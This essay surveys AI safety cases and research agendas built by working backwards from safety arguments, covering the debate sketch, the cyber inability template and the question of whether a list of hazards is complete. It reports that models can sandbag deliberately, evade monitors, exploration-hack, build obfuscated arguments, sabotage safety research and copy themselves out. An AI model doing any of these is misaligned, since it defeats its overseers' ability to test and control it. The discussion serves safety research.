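# Blind Spots of AI Safety Research Agendas Derived from Safety Argument Templates

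## How a safety argument becomes a list of research problems

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their developers did not intend. Many researchers in the field start from a method or a puzzle that looks promising. Others write down the argument a developer would have to make to show that a powerful model is safe, then work on the parts that nobody can yet support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has built its work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) around this second approach.

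### Safety cases, templates and sketches

A safety case lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The term comes from older industries, and nuclear plants, railways and airlines all use safety cases. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, energy and transport companies mostly showed that their equipment was safe by following design rules. Critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking through whether the whole system was safe. With a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

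A complete safety case has a scope (which system, in whose hands, under what conditions), an objective, an argument and the evidence for it. The objective can be a number, such as Buhl and colleagues' example of a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. A safety case differs from a collection of test results because the developer has to explain why the results are enough. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Some critics think they create false assurance, while most practitioners consider them effective.

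UK AISI judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for AI models much more capable than those of 2024, but researchers can still write an outline. A safety argument template is a reusable outline of claims and sub-claims that a developer fills in with evidence about a particular system. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework of such templates. A safety case sketch is a best guess at one future safety case, with its gaps left visible. The writer of a sketch has to make many guesses about how the developer will train the model, where it will run and what testers may do to it. AISI accepts that these guesses make a sketch less widely usable than a template, but argues that people find holes more easily in a detailed argument than in a general one. It recommends using both.

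### What a developer could argue

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the available arguments into four types, and most later work uses their scheme.

An inability argument holds that a model cannot cause a particular harm. UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* (2024) uses cyberattacks as its example. The developer lists ways the model could add to cyber risk, specifying an attacker, a method and a target for each. For example, an amateur might use the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer needs to test only the easiest attacks, since a model that fails at these will very likely fail at harder ones. The developer then picks proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real attacks (here, hacking exercises), and runs the model on them. If the model fails, and the testers have tried hard enough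 to draw out its abilities, the developer concludes that it adds no unacceptable risk. AISI warns that this conclusion weakens as test scores approach the danger threshold, and that a capable model might fail on purpose.

In a control argument, the claim is that measures around the model would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a model could develop a weapon of mass destruction if it had free use of the internet, but monitoring systems would stop it.

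In an alignment argument, which Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but reliably will not. Suppose the developer finds that the model obeys its rules in a wide range of tests, including attempts to talk it out of them. The developer must then argue that it will keep obeying them after release, which is much harder. Users may collectively put more effort into breaking the model than the testers did. A rare input that no tester tried may trigger terrible behaviour. Or the model may be behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave.

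Finally, a deference argument relies on AI advisers' claim that another AI system is safe, after an alignment argument has shown that people can trust those advisers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these types in roughly this order as models grow more powerful. They also graded sixteen example arguments on how practical each is, how much confidence it could give and whether it would still work for very powerful models. None got full marks on all three. Alignment arguments in particular will probably need fundamental research, but researchers still have to decide which research to do.

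### Working backwards from the claim

Backward chaining is a way of deciding. The researcher starts from the claim that a developer must eventually support and asks what is missing. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk by a member of AISI's alignment team, goes through the procedure, and the research agenda that UK AISI published in May 2025 sets it out at more length. It comes down to five steps:

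1. Choose a top-level claim, such as "this model is safe to use on this range of problems".
2. Split it into sub-claims that would together establish it. Keep splitting until a proof or an experiment could settle each one.
3. Mark every sub-claim for which adequate evidence or theory does not yet exist. Each of these is a gap.
4. Restate each gap as a problem that a specialist could take on without following the rest of the argument. It might be a conjecture to prove, or a test to run on today's models.
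5. Find the specialists and pay them. Pfau wants many attempts at each problem, by different methods.

Splitting the main safety claim into parts takes the most judgement. A developer who divides "this model will not cause a catastrophe" into separate dangers must also claim that the list leaves out nothing important. Showing that the model avoids each listed danger cannot settle this completeness claim.

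### A worked example: the debate sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest application of the method so far. It addresses a problem in training. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that humans judge to be good, and this stops working once models do work that people cannot check. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors proposed in 2018, is one possible remedy. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. The debaters narrow the dispute as they go, so that the judge has to settle only a small point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change that one debater wrote and the other checks for bugs. After a few exchanges they may disagree only about which version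 of a library is running, and a human can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

Buhl and colleagues imagine a slightly superhuman model that an AI company uses for its own research. The model works for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing what would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. The main fear is sabotage, for instance through faked results. To show that the model will not cause an unacceptable outcome, the developer must defend four key claims:

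1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well. More exactly, training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do appreciably better by changing its policy.
2. The game rewards correct answers. In any such equilibrium the model is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. The model's behaviour stays similar in use. Because training continues during deployment, the error rate never drifts past a somewhat larger fraction ε.
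4. With an error rate of ε, the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Suppose that successful sabotage takes at least Z bad actions. A model that takes n actions at error rate ε will make about εn mistakes, so the developer can tolerate this error rate only if εn stays well below Z. In an invented example, a model that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of one in a thousand makes about ten mistakes, too few if sabotage takes a hundred. Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that each mistake is the move of a maximally competent adversary.

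They also give a version for losses that add up gradually. Over T steps, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is at most of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ρ is the most that any single decision can cost and k is the delay before retraining. The first term grows more slowly than T, so its share per step shrinks over time. The second term does not shrink: it costs up to ρε′ at every step for as long as the model runs. The argument therefore works only where single decisions are cheap. If one bad action could be catastrophic, the claim that errors are tolerable fails at once, and so does the claim about behaviour in use, because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues say openly that the most dangerous future systems will probably not meet this condition.

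One claim in the safety argument is that the debate game rewards correct answers, which is hard to verify when people cannot check those answers. Buhl and colleagues therefore imagine a procedure, M, that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge rule on every branch. M is far too large to run, but it gives the developer something to compare debate with. The original claim then splits into two claims, that the model's answers match M's, give or take small disturbances, and that M's answers are mostly true even when slightly disturbed.

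The main threat to the match with M is the obfuscated argument, a false argument in which neither debater can find the flaw, even if both know there is one. Irving described its discovery to 80,000 Hours in June 2026. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes kept fixing flaws in the rules until one would not go away. A dishonest debater could make a long, complicated argument that contained an error, then reasonably ask why an honest opponent could not point to it. In the formal version, a dishonest debater can build such an argument in polynomial time (a feasible amount of computing), but the honest one would need exponential time (an infeasible amount) to refute it. M would catch the error because it checks every branch, but a real debate might miss it and reach a different answer from M's.

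So "avoid obfuscated arguments" goes on the list of open problems, and a proof that some debate protocol approximates M would count as a solution. A complexity theorist can work on that without any view about datacentres or sabotage. But this problem, the best-known gap in the method's own showcase, came from an experiment. Barnes found it by watching people argue and reported it in 2020, years before the sketch. UK AISI grants that the problems on its list were not new, but says the sketch made clear exactly what a solution has to do and what it may assume, which is useful.

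Brown-Cohen and colleagues then proposed a new protocol to address the problem of obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, breaks the answer into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each. The prover picks a sub-claim to pursue and must say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If the prover has buried an error where neither side can find it, the estimator can assign low probabilities and the prover can't show that any particular one is unreasonable, so obfuscation no longer helps the prover.

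This requires an assumption called stability, which means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims. For example, a chain of a hundred independent steps holds about 90% of the time if each step is 99.9% likely, but only about 37% of the time if each is 99% likely. No human judge can reliably tell 99% from 99.9%, so the protocol rejects an argument like this whether or not it is true, which is safe but unhelpful.

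The debate sketch also has a separate line for stability, under the requirement that M's answers stay true when slightly disturbed. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to support this claim, so that branch of the argument ends in a blank space for evidence. AISI's agenda names problems that correspond to this gap. One is "stability threshold theorems". Mathematicians already know how to turn unstable computations into stable ones in some theoretical settings, and AISI would like similar results for arguments in ordinary language. Another is to find out by experiment, with people and with models, whether instability is a problem in practice.

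The prover-estimator result replaced a general obstacle with a narrower one, which is roughly the kind of progress the method is meant to produce. An early version had an error in its main theorem, which three other researchers found and repaired, joining as authors. Irving, who worked on both papers, still said in the June interview that there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

Other branches of the argument also have gaps. The claim that training has taught the model to play well depends on ruling out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since studied it experimentally in *Exploration Hacking*, and they cite the debate sketch as one of their reasons. Buhl and colleagues do not think the whole argument is strong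 with current techniques.

### Why AISI chose this method

UK AISI's case for the method starts from a coordination problem. The value of one piece of alignment research often depends on what other researchers are doing. A debate protocol that is safe in theory is of little use if no practical training method can reach its equilibrium, and the person who designs the protocol may know nothing about training. These dependencies are hard to see, so a sketch writes them down. AISI argues that researchers who cannot see them drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable, and neglect others even when much depends on them.

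Splitting a safety argument into separate problems also lets people work in parallel. One of AISI's examples is "eliciting bad contexts", which means finding the inputs on which an apparently well-behaved model would behave badly. Interpretability researchers (who study what goes on inside models) can work on this problem without understanding an entire network, while the people designing debate protocols can assume it has been solved. AISI thinks most of its problems can be separated this way, and that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using only the problems already listed. Many of them would come from outside the field, since a complexity theorist or a cognitive scientist can work on a well-defined problem without first becoming an expert on AI risk.

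The exercise may change researchers' minds as well as organise their work. In the discussion under the agenda, a team member wrote that the exercise had made exploration hacking look like a larger share of the whole problem than before. This is one person's report, but the method should have this kind of effect if it works.

Funding came through the Alignment Project, which AISI runs with companies, charities and other governments. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the first grants, drawn from about £27 million, went to 60 projects in eight countries. Even in this fund, AISI did not rely on backward chaining alone. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the questions by discipline and invites proposals on problems that it does not list. A repeat looks unlikely for now, as UK AISI's *The Alignment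 Project* gives no date for a second round and says that AISI does not expect a similar programme in 2026.

Irving and Pfau, two of the method's main developers, have since co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit announced in 2026. It is pursuing several theoretical and experimental bets, any of which could fail. These include debate and a better scientific understanding of deep learning, the technique behind all current frontier models. Irving gave family reasons for leaving AISI, so his departure should not be read as a judgment on the agenda, but Resolution's work covers much more than a single sketch would justify.

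*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes up safety engineers' complaints about how AI researchers use safety cases. For choosing research, though, the most important objection is that researchers who derive their problems from an argument will find only problems that fit it. The argument's outline may be wrong, it may omit a hazard nobody has thought of, and some basic science may matter a great deal without supporting any claim yet written down. A reader of AISI's agenda made a small version of this point in the same discussion, saying that the agenda seemed to lack problems about how to build up vague concepts safely when they are too big to define in advance. Dictionary learning, a technique for breaking a neural network's internal activity into recognisable concepts, is a larger test of the objection. Auditors of frontier models now use it, but its origins are mixed, because researchers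 took it up for language models partly to understand how networks work and partly in the hope that a complete list of a model's concepts would support claims about its safety.

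## How a template can fix which questions are asked

Every safety argument template is a first draft, and its writers usually say so. A draft does no harm while people keep rewriting it. The worry is that they will stop, and that researchers will go on answering the draft's questions after better ones have come up. That could happen in five steps:

1. Someone publishes a provisional outline.
2. Other people cite it and build on it.
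3. Researchers produce evidence that fits its claims.
4. Company policies, government reports and funders refer to it.
5. Changing the outline becomes expensive, because so much other work would have to change with it.

An outline can become fixed through sensible choices. A researcher who reuses a known outline saves time and gets readers who already know the terms, and a funder can compare proposals more easily when they all address the same claims. There is good evidence that AI safety has gone through the early steps of this process, but much less that its outline has become hard to change, which is what would make it fixed rather than just popular.

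### What a wrong outline could cost

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters for choosing research. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. Project A might measure how well amateurs do at hacking exercises, which helps a developer argue that a model adds nothing to their skills. Project B might develop a way to tell whether a model is hiding something, which helps somewhat with that argument and more with others.

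| | Value under the current structure | Value under a rival structure | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Project B | 4 | 8 | 6 |

A funder who scores projects only against the current structure picks A, which scores 10 to B's 4. If developers are equally likely to end up using either structure, B is better, with an expected score of 6 to A's 5. Let p be the chance that they use the current structure. Then A is worth 10p and B is worth 4p + 8(1 − p), so A is better only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. A funder who is 80% sure of the current structure should still pick A. Betting on one structure can be reasonable, but the funder has to estimate p first, and someone who works backwards from a single argument may never think to do that.

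Freezing makes this worse, because p depends partly on what people fund. If most groups choose projects like A, developers will have plenty of evidence for the current structure and little for the rival, so the current structure will probably last. Project A will look like a good choice in hindsight, even if the rival would have led to a better safety argument.

### From one paper to an international report

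*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York, traces one family of safety arguments over about two years, beginning with two papers from 2024. Clymer and colleagues proposed the four types of argument, from inability to deference. Buhl and colleagues argued for using safety cases on frontier AI, while warning that there was "little clarity" about what these would look like. UK AISI made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and its researchers and their collaborators began developing arguments of these types, including a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks and a sketch of a control argument. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to this work where their safety frameworks discuss safety cases. Two international documents from 2025, the International AI Safety Report and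 the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, use the two founding papers to define "safety case".

The outline spread quickly, but citing a paper for a definition doesn't commit anyone to that paper's list of argument types. The spread was also less independent than it looks. Feakins and colleagues list thirteen representative documents, including two company frameworks, and nine of the thirteen have Geoffrey Irving, Joshua Clymer or Marie Buhl as an author. A small group mostly extending its own work can drop an idea more easily than a whole profession can. On the other hand, none of the research on the list had passed formal peer review, so outsiders had had few formal chances to object.

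Clymer and colleagues recommended that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The International AI Safety Report cited the recommendation. Feakins and colleagues point out that the UK's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases had meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Risk cases may still turn out to be a good idea for AI, but it is a bit alarming that the recommendation reached an international report on the basis of a short passage in a single paper.

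The same papers also argue mainly about release. Clymer and colleagues concentrated on deployment decisions, and the cyber template does too, though both mention that earlier decisions matter. In other industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers test what happens when a bird hits an aircraft engine, but the engine is safe to fly mainly because they made careful decisions throughout its development. A developer who argues only at the point of release ends up saying that testers looked for problems and found no serious ones. This makes research on better tests look useful, but leaves no obvious place for questions such as what to leave out of the training data. Later work from AISI does discuss the earlier stages, but Feakins and colleagues think it does so in too little detail. Of the patterns in this history, the focus on release is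 the most likely to have become fixed.

Clymer and colleagues had suggested turning safety case arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object to templates mostly because they could lead to this, which they say would defeat the purpose of safety cases. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the developer argues how a particular system meets it in its own setting, and the argument changes as the system does. A mandatory template would bring back the fixed rules that safety cases were supposed to replace.

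They still want some standards for AI, including something like the safety integrity levels of older industries, which set how much a safety measure must reduce a risk. They count the lack of agreed requirements among the hardest problems in the field. This is compatible with their warning against hardening if a standard sets the amount of risk reduction and leaves the argument open, although they do not say this explicitly. They give no example of this hardening in frontier AI so far.

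Lee and colleagues offer some evidence both for and against the idea that a template fixes which questions are asked. Their 2026 framework of reusable templates draws on a review of 112 studies and divides arguments up differently from Clymer and colleagues. Its types include demonstrative arguments (the safeguards together meet a safety criterion), comparative arguments (the system is no worse than what people use now) and normative arguments (the developer followed a recognised standard). They call these categories descriptive and expect them to overlap. Their classification appeared two years after the previous one, which suggests that the field has not settled on an outline.

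A library of templates built from existing work will tend to have the same proportions as that work. The review's summary lists 38 studies as core references for demonstrative arguments and only nine for comparative ones. Lee and colleagues also propose software that would help developers build safety cases, let regulators check them for completeness, and store the approved ones. If regulators adopted it, changing the template would mean changing the software too, and perhaps reopening approved cases. That would make the template harder to revise, but this is a guess, since nobody has adopted such a system yet.

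### Inside the cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) contains the full version of AISI's cyberattack example. The template's main claim is that a model lacks the ability to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. To support this claim, the paper first splits cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble attacks seen before, and novel ones.

For conventional attacks, the argument moves from risk models (each a combination of attacker, method and target) to hacking exercises. In the main example, the AI model raises a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at attacking critical national infrastructure. One set of exercises covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. In each exercise, the AI model has to retrieve a hidden string of text, so a computer can score the result. The developer then compares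 the scores with a threshold.

Almost every link in this argument gives someone a research question:

- How well do real non-experts and apprentices do on these exercises with only a search engine? Without that baseline, the threshold means very little.
- Does success at the exercises predict success against a real system?
- Does the model add more risk when a person consults it in a chat window, or when it works as an agent with its own tools?
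- Would extra training on examples of the task reveal abilities that ordinary prompting misses, or that the model is hiding?

These are good questions, and probably no one would have stated them this precisely without writing the argument down. But the template has no place for several others. Its claims are about skill, so a model could pass even if it let existing criminals launch far more attacks at their current skill level. Every risk model involves a human attacker, which leaves out AI systems that attack on their own. The template also leaves out the help a model might give defenders, because Goemans and colleagues assume the acceptable level of risk is decided elsewhere.

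The developer does not test the model against novel attacks before release, but promises to watch for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues themselves name the main defeaters: harm could arrive faster than anyone can respond, nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and a company has strong reasons not to switch off its own product.

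They also acknowledge that their division into conventional and novel attacks covers every attack only because "novel" means whatever is not conventional. They acknowledge assuming, without evidence, that careless testing and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons a test would miss an ability. They say that doubt about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

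Existing tests seem to have shaped this template more than the template led researchers to produce evidence that fits its claims. Developers were already running hacking exercises, and Goemans and colleagues wanted to make explicit the argument that those tests implied. The template was therefore based on what companies found practical to measure in 2024. Jang and colleagues' research on exploration hacking is a clearer case of work done to fit a claim, though the debate sketch was only one of their reasons for doing it.

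### When the models outgrew the template

Developers can no longer make the template's main claim about their strongest models. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, above the High rating it had given its earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model in September, confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A developer can't argue that such a model is unable to help an amateur. OpenAI's case for releasing it combines control and alignment arguments, citing safeguards against misuse, monitoring and better alignment.

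Anthropic is in a similar position. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. The two are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), released with the next version in November, states that the company can offer Fable to all users because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

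Some of what the template left out turned out to be central. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies given only a high-level goal. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called autonomous attacks and novel attacks speculative, leaving the first to future research and the second to monitoring after release. Less than two years later, a publicly released model had crossed a threshold defined by autonomy and novelty.

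The omission is only weak evidence for the freezing story, because it did not stop anybody from asking the question. OpenAI took its threshold from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge dangerous capabilities, and tested for it. Both companies changed their argument when the evidence changed. Clymer and colleagues had predicted this kind of move from inability arguments to other types, so their wider scheme allowed for it. Their four types may be so broad that nearly any safety argument would fit, but categories that broad can't restrict research much.

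The template did include the right question about deliberate underperformance, and only the estimate went out of date. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI found that when testers push Astra to evade monitoring, it can deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it.

The research behind inability arguments also remained useful. Anthropic still makes such arguments about other dangers. In the Fable and Mythos 5.1 card, it judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts whom someone would need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and that it remains well below the company's own staff at AI research. Cyber tests also help a developer decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so it chose safeguards similar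 to those on two earlier models. In the calculation above, Project A was worth nothing under the rival structure. In practice such work kept some of its value, so betting on the current structure was less risky than the invented numbers suggest.

### Whether safety cases bias the people who write them

A template might also narrow research by changing what people hope to find. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes this argument about safety cases in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). Greenblatt expects that trying to argue a model is safe will harm the writer's judgement, especially if the company would release the model anyway, because the writer is then under pressure to make the case look as good as possible. Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports, which collect the strongest evidence for and against danger and need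 not give a verdict.

Greenblatt sets out a serious reply to this. Evidence about these risks will probably be sparse, and companies can choose not to look for it. In that situation, people are likely to see a reason to pause if they are told that the company cannot show its system is safe, but a reason to go ahead if they are told that nobody has compelling evidence of danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers. But he expects that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and he doubts that pointing out a bad safety case would trigger strong action. He might still have companies try to write one as a part of the risk report that other people can criticise.

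The safety engineers reply that Greenblatt has described safety cases done badly. They use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely serves to rubber-stamp a decision. In a proper safety case, Feakins and colleagues say, the team collects evidence about risk throughout development and bases the argument on it. They count Greenblatt as an ally because they make much the same complaint about how AI researchers use the method.

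This answer only partly addresses Greenblatt's objection, because it explains what a safety case should be, while he is predicting what companies under commercial pressure will actually write. In an earlier paper, *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concede that confirmation bias is a credible criticism and that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. Greenblatt offers no data either, so for now both sides are making informed guesses.

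The worry seems less serious for research agendas than for companies. A researcher who works backwards from a sketch has no product to release and gets credit for finding where the argument fails. Some bias may remain, because it is easier to check whether each claim holds than to ask whether these are the right claims.

Anthropic has moved partway towards Greenblatt's format and now publishes risk reports. In its September system card, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. The card also has a section updating the company's "claims and core argument" about that risk, so Anthropic has kept a structured argument alongside the new format.

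### How much has frozen

AISI's researchers have never presented their outlines as final. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues call even their templates rough arguments. Their open questions include choices as basic as how to state the top-level claim and which notation to use.

They can also say that an explicit structure makes errors easier to find, as the cyber template shows. Feakins and colleagues noticed that its claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. They could identify the claim as C2.2 because Goemans and colleagues had numbered everything, though numbering does not help with a claim that nobody has written down. If a developer had published only test results and a monitoring plan, the same gap would have been there, but critics would have found it much harder to point to.

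Engineers do have methods that make revision less work. In a modular safety case, a team can change one part without redoing the whole, although Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say it is an open question how widely people will adopt this. They also found very few reports of organisations reusing each other's argument patterns. That might suggest that templates do not spread easily in older industries, but few practitioners publish their experiences, so plenty of reuse could have gone unreported.

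The closest thing to direct evidence that a template is very hard to change comes from company policy. Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for about a year for Anthropic to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, described the process as long and effortful, but Anthropic did adopt a third version in February 2026. Much of the difficulty of changing a policy like this is that other people have relied on its promises, and people don't rely on a research sketch in that way.

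Templates may plausibly have frozen the set of questions researchers ask, but nobody has shown that this has happened. A few outlines spread quickly from a small group into policy documents, and a narrow focus on release came with them. Feakins and colleagues do not identify any valuable research that went undone because a template left it out. This is only weak evidence against freezing, since research that nobody did leaves no papers. The cyber template is better evidence against it, because when its main claim failed, leading developers made a different argument.

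A more direct test would be to see whether outlines change after things go wrong. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins mention this in passing, when they give a hypothetical example of what research on safety cases might find: accidents never change the high-level structure of a safety case across several organisations. If a study found this, the argument that templates freeze outlines would be much stronger. The nuclear industry alone has more than half a century of safety cases to examine.

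## Hazards that no claim in the argument names

Developers gave up the cyber template's main claim after tests showed that it no longer held for their strongest models. Nobody runs a test like that for a hazard that no claim names, so a developer could support every claim in a safety argument and still release a dangerous model.

### The claim that the list is complete

A short derivation shows how much a safety argument depends on the completeness claim, that its list of hazards leaves out nothing important. If the list is complete and every claim about the listed hazards holds, the system is safe. The chance that the system is safe is therefore at least the chance that both of these things are true. By the ordinary rule for joint probabilities,

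P(safe) ≥ P(list complete) × P(all claims hold | list complete)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Take three independent claims, each 98% likely to hold, and an 80% chance that the list is complete. All three claims hold with probability 0.98³, or about 0.941, and multiplying by 0.80 gives 0.753. The numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison between two ways of spending a research budget.

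| | Each claim | Completeness | Lower bound on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.753 |
| Better evidence for all three claims | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| A more complete list | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.847 |

Halving the doubt about the list of hazards raises the bound about four times as much as halving the doubt about a claim. Even perfect evidence for all three claims would leave the bound at 0.80.

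This is only a lower bound, and it can mislead, because an overlooked hazard may never cause harm. Suppose that an incomplete list makes the system unsafe only one time in ten, that a false claim always does, and that the claims are equally likely to hold whether or not the list is complete. The starting chance of safety is then about 0.922. Better evidence for the claims raises it to 0.951, while a more complete list raises it only to 0.932, so better evidence now helps more, whereas the bound favoured a more complete list. The bound measures how much safety the argument can demonstrate, but choosing research also requires a view about how harmful omissions tend to be.

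Nobody can measure the completeness term well, since that would require knowing something about hazards nobody has thought of. One careful person might estimate it at 0.95 and another at 0.5, with little evidence to settle the disagreement.

### Why completeness rarely becomes a research problem

Backward chaining depends on giving each gap in the safety argument to a specialist, but the problem "show that we have left nothing out" is hard to delegate. No single proof or experiment would settle it, and the specialist would need to understand the model, its users and the setting.

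Progress is also hard to recognise. If a team searches for new hazards for six months and finds none, it can't easily tell whether the existing list is complete or the search was poor. Finding one shows that the list was incomplete, so the developer's safety case looks worse until someone deals with the new hazard.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the doubts in an argument by applying Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, to the cyber inability template. They found that to be 95% sure of a fragment with just seven components, a developer must be 99.3% sure of each one. They used two methods, multiplying the probabilities and adding up the doubts, which give about the same figure because seven doubts of 0.7% come to roughly 5%. They expect developers to find such confidence very hard to reach,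 especially when judging uncertain future events. They note that an argument with several independent routes to the same conclusion might do better.

Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist of defeaters for cyber inability arguments. The checklist helps with doubts that somebody has already had, but it may also be incomplete. For a comprehensive search, they recommend outside "safety-case red-teamers" whose explicit job is to find flaws in the reasoning, because they think developers will inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. This should help as long as the outsiders don't share the developers' blind spots.

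Their method for prioritizing defeaters shows why unknown ones get neglected. It ranks each doubt by how much it would damage the argument, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. These criteria are sensible, but nobody can estimate them for a defeater that nobody has thought of. A team that follows the ranking will spend its time on the doubts it already has, unless it sets aside some effort for finding new ones.

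### How companies handle threats they do not understand

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a similar complaint about the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligent AI, but the opinions are their own. They compare the frameworks' task to crossing a minefield, where you have to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid stepping on the ones you can't detect yet. They found that most of the frameworks attempted the first task and a few did some of the second, but the third was "largely absent".

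Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic's March 2025 policy called for a compelling case that the company was not overlooking any threat with substantial risk, but it left out highly persuasive models because Anthropic did not think persuasion was understood well enough to include. Collman and colleagues reply that a lack of understanding does not justify leaving it out, though an estimate showing the risk to be small would.

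They want companies to assume that they have probably missed something important, and to publish estimates of total risk that include unknown unknowns. They accept that such a number may be a guess. A guess may not add much, but it would at least let critics see how much risk a company was assuming away. They also describe how investigators in the oil industry use accidents and near misses to move risks from "unknown" to "known", with a plan or a manager's signature attached. This depends on people surviving near misses and reporting them.

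The frameworks they reviewed date from December 2023 to March 2025, and Anthropic has since partly addressed the complaint. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an explicit completeness claim. The section on misalignment in high-stakes settings describes eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. The seventh of the section's eight main claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient". The report discusses this claim in about two pages, compared with nine for the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed). The support for the completeness claim seems to come mostly from staff having thought hard about what else could go wrong.

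Three other claims in that section concern misalignment that nobody has yet found. Anthropic argues that a serious fault would probably have shown up in training, testing or use, so it does not have to name each possible one. This handles unnamed hazards better than trying to list them all, but it works only if models can't hide what they are doing, which is why the claim about covert capabilities gets so much space.

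A list of hazards can easily miss an ordinary one. Anthropic's February 2026 report, for example, did not consider the platforms where contractors talk to models and give feedback for training as a source of risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse on those platforms. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the lapse increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it revised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. An outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms.

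Biological weapons had been on Anthropic's list of dangers for years, but the list omitted a place where the safeguards were not running. A list can therefore include the right hazard and still omit a route to it.

### How researchers found emergent misalignment

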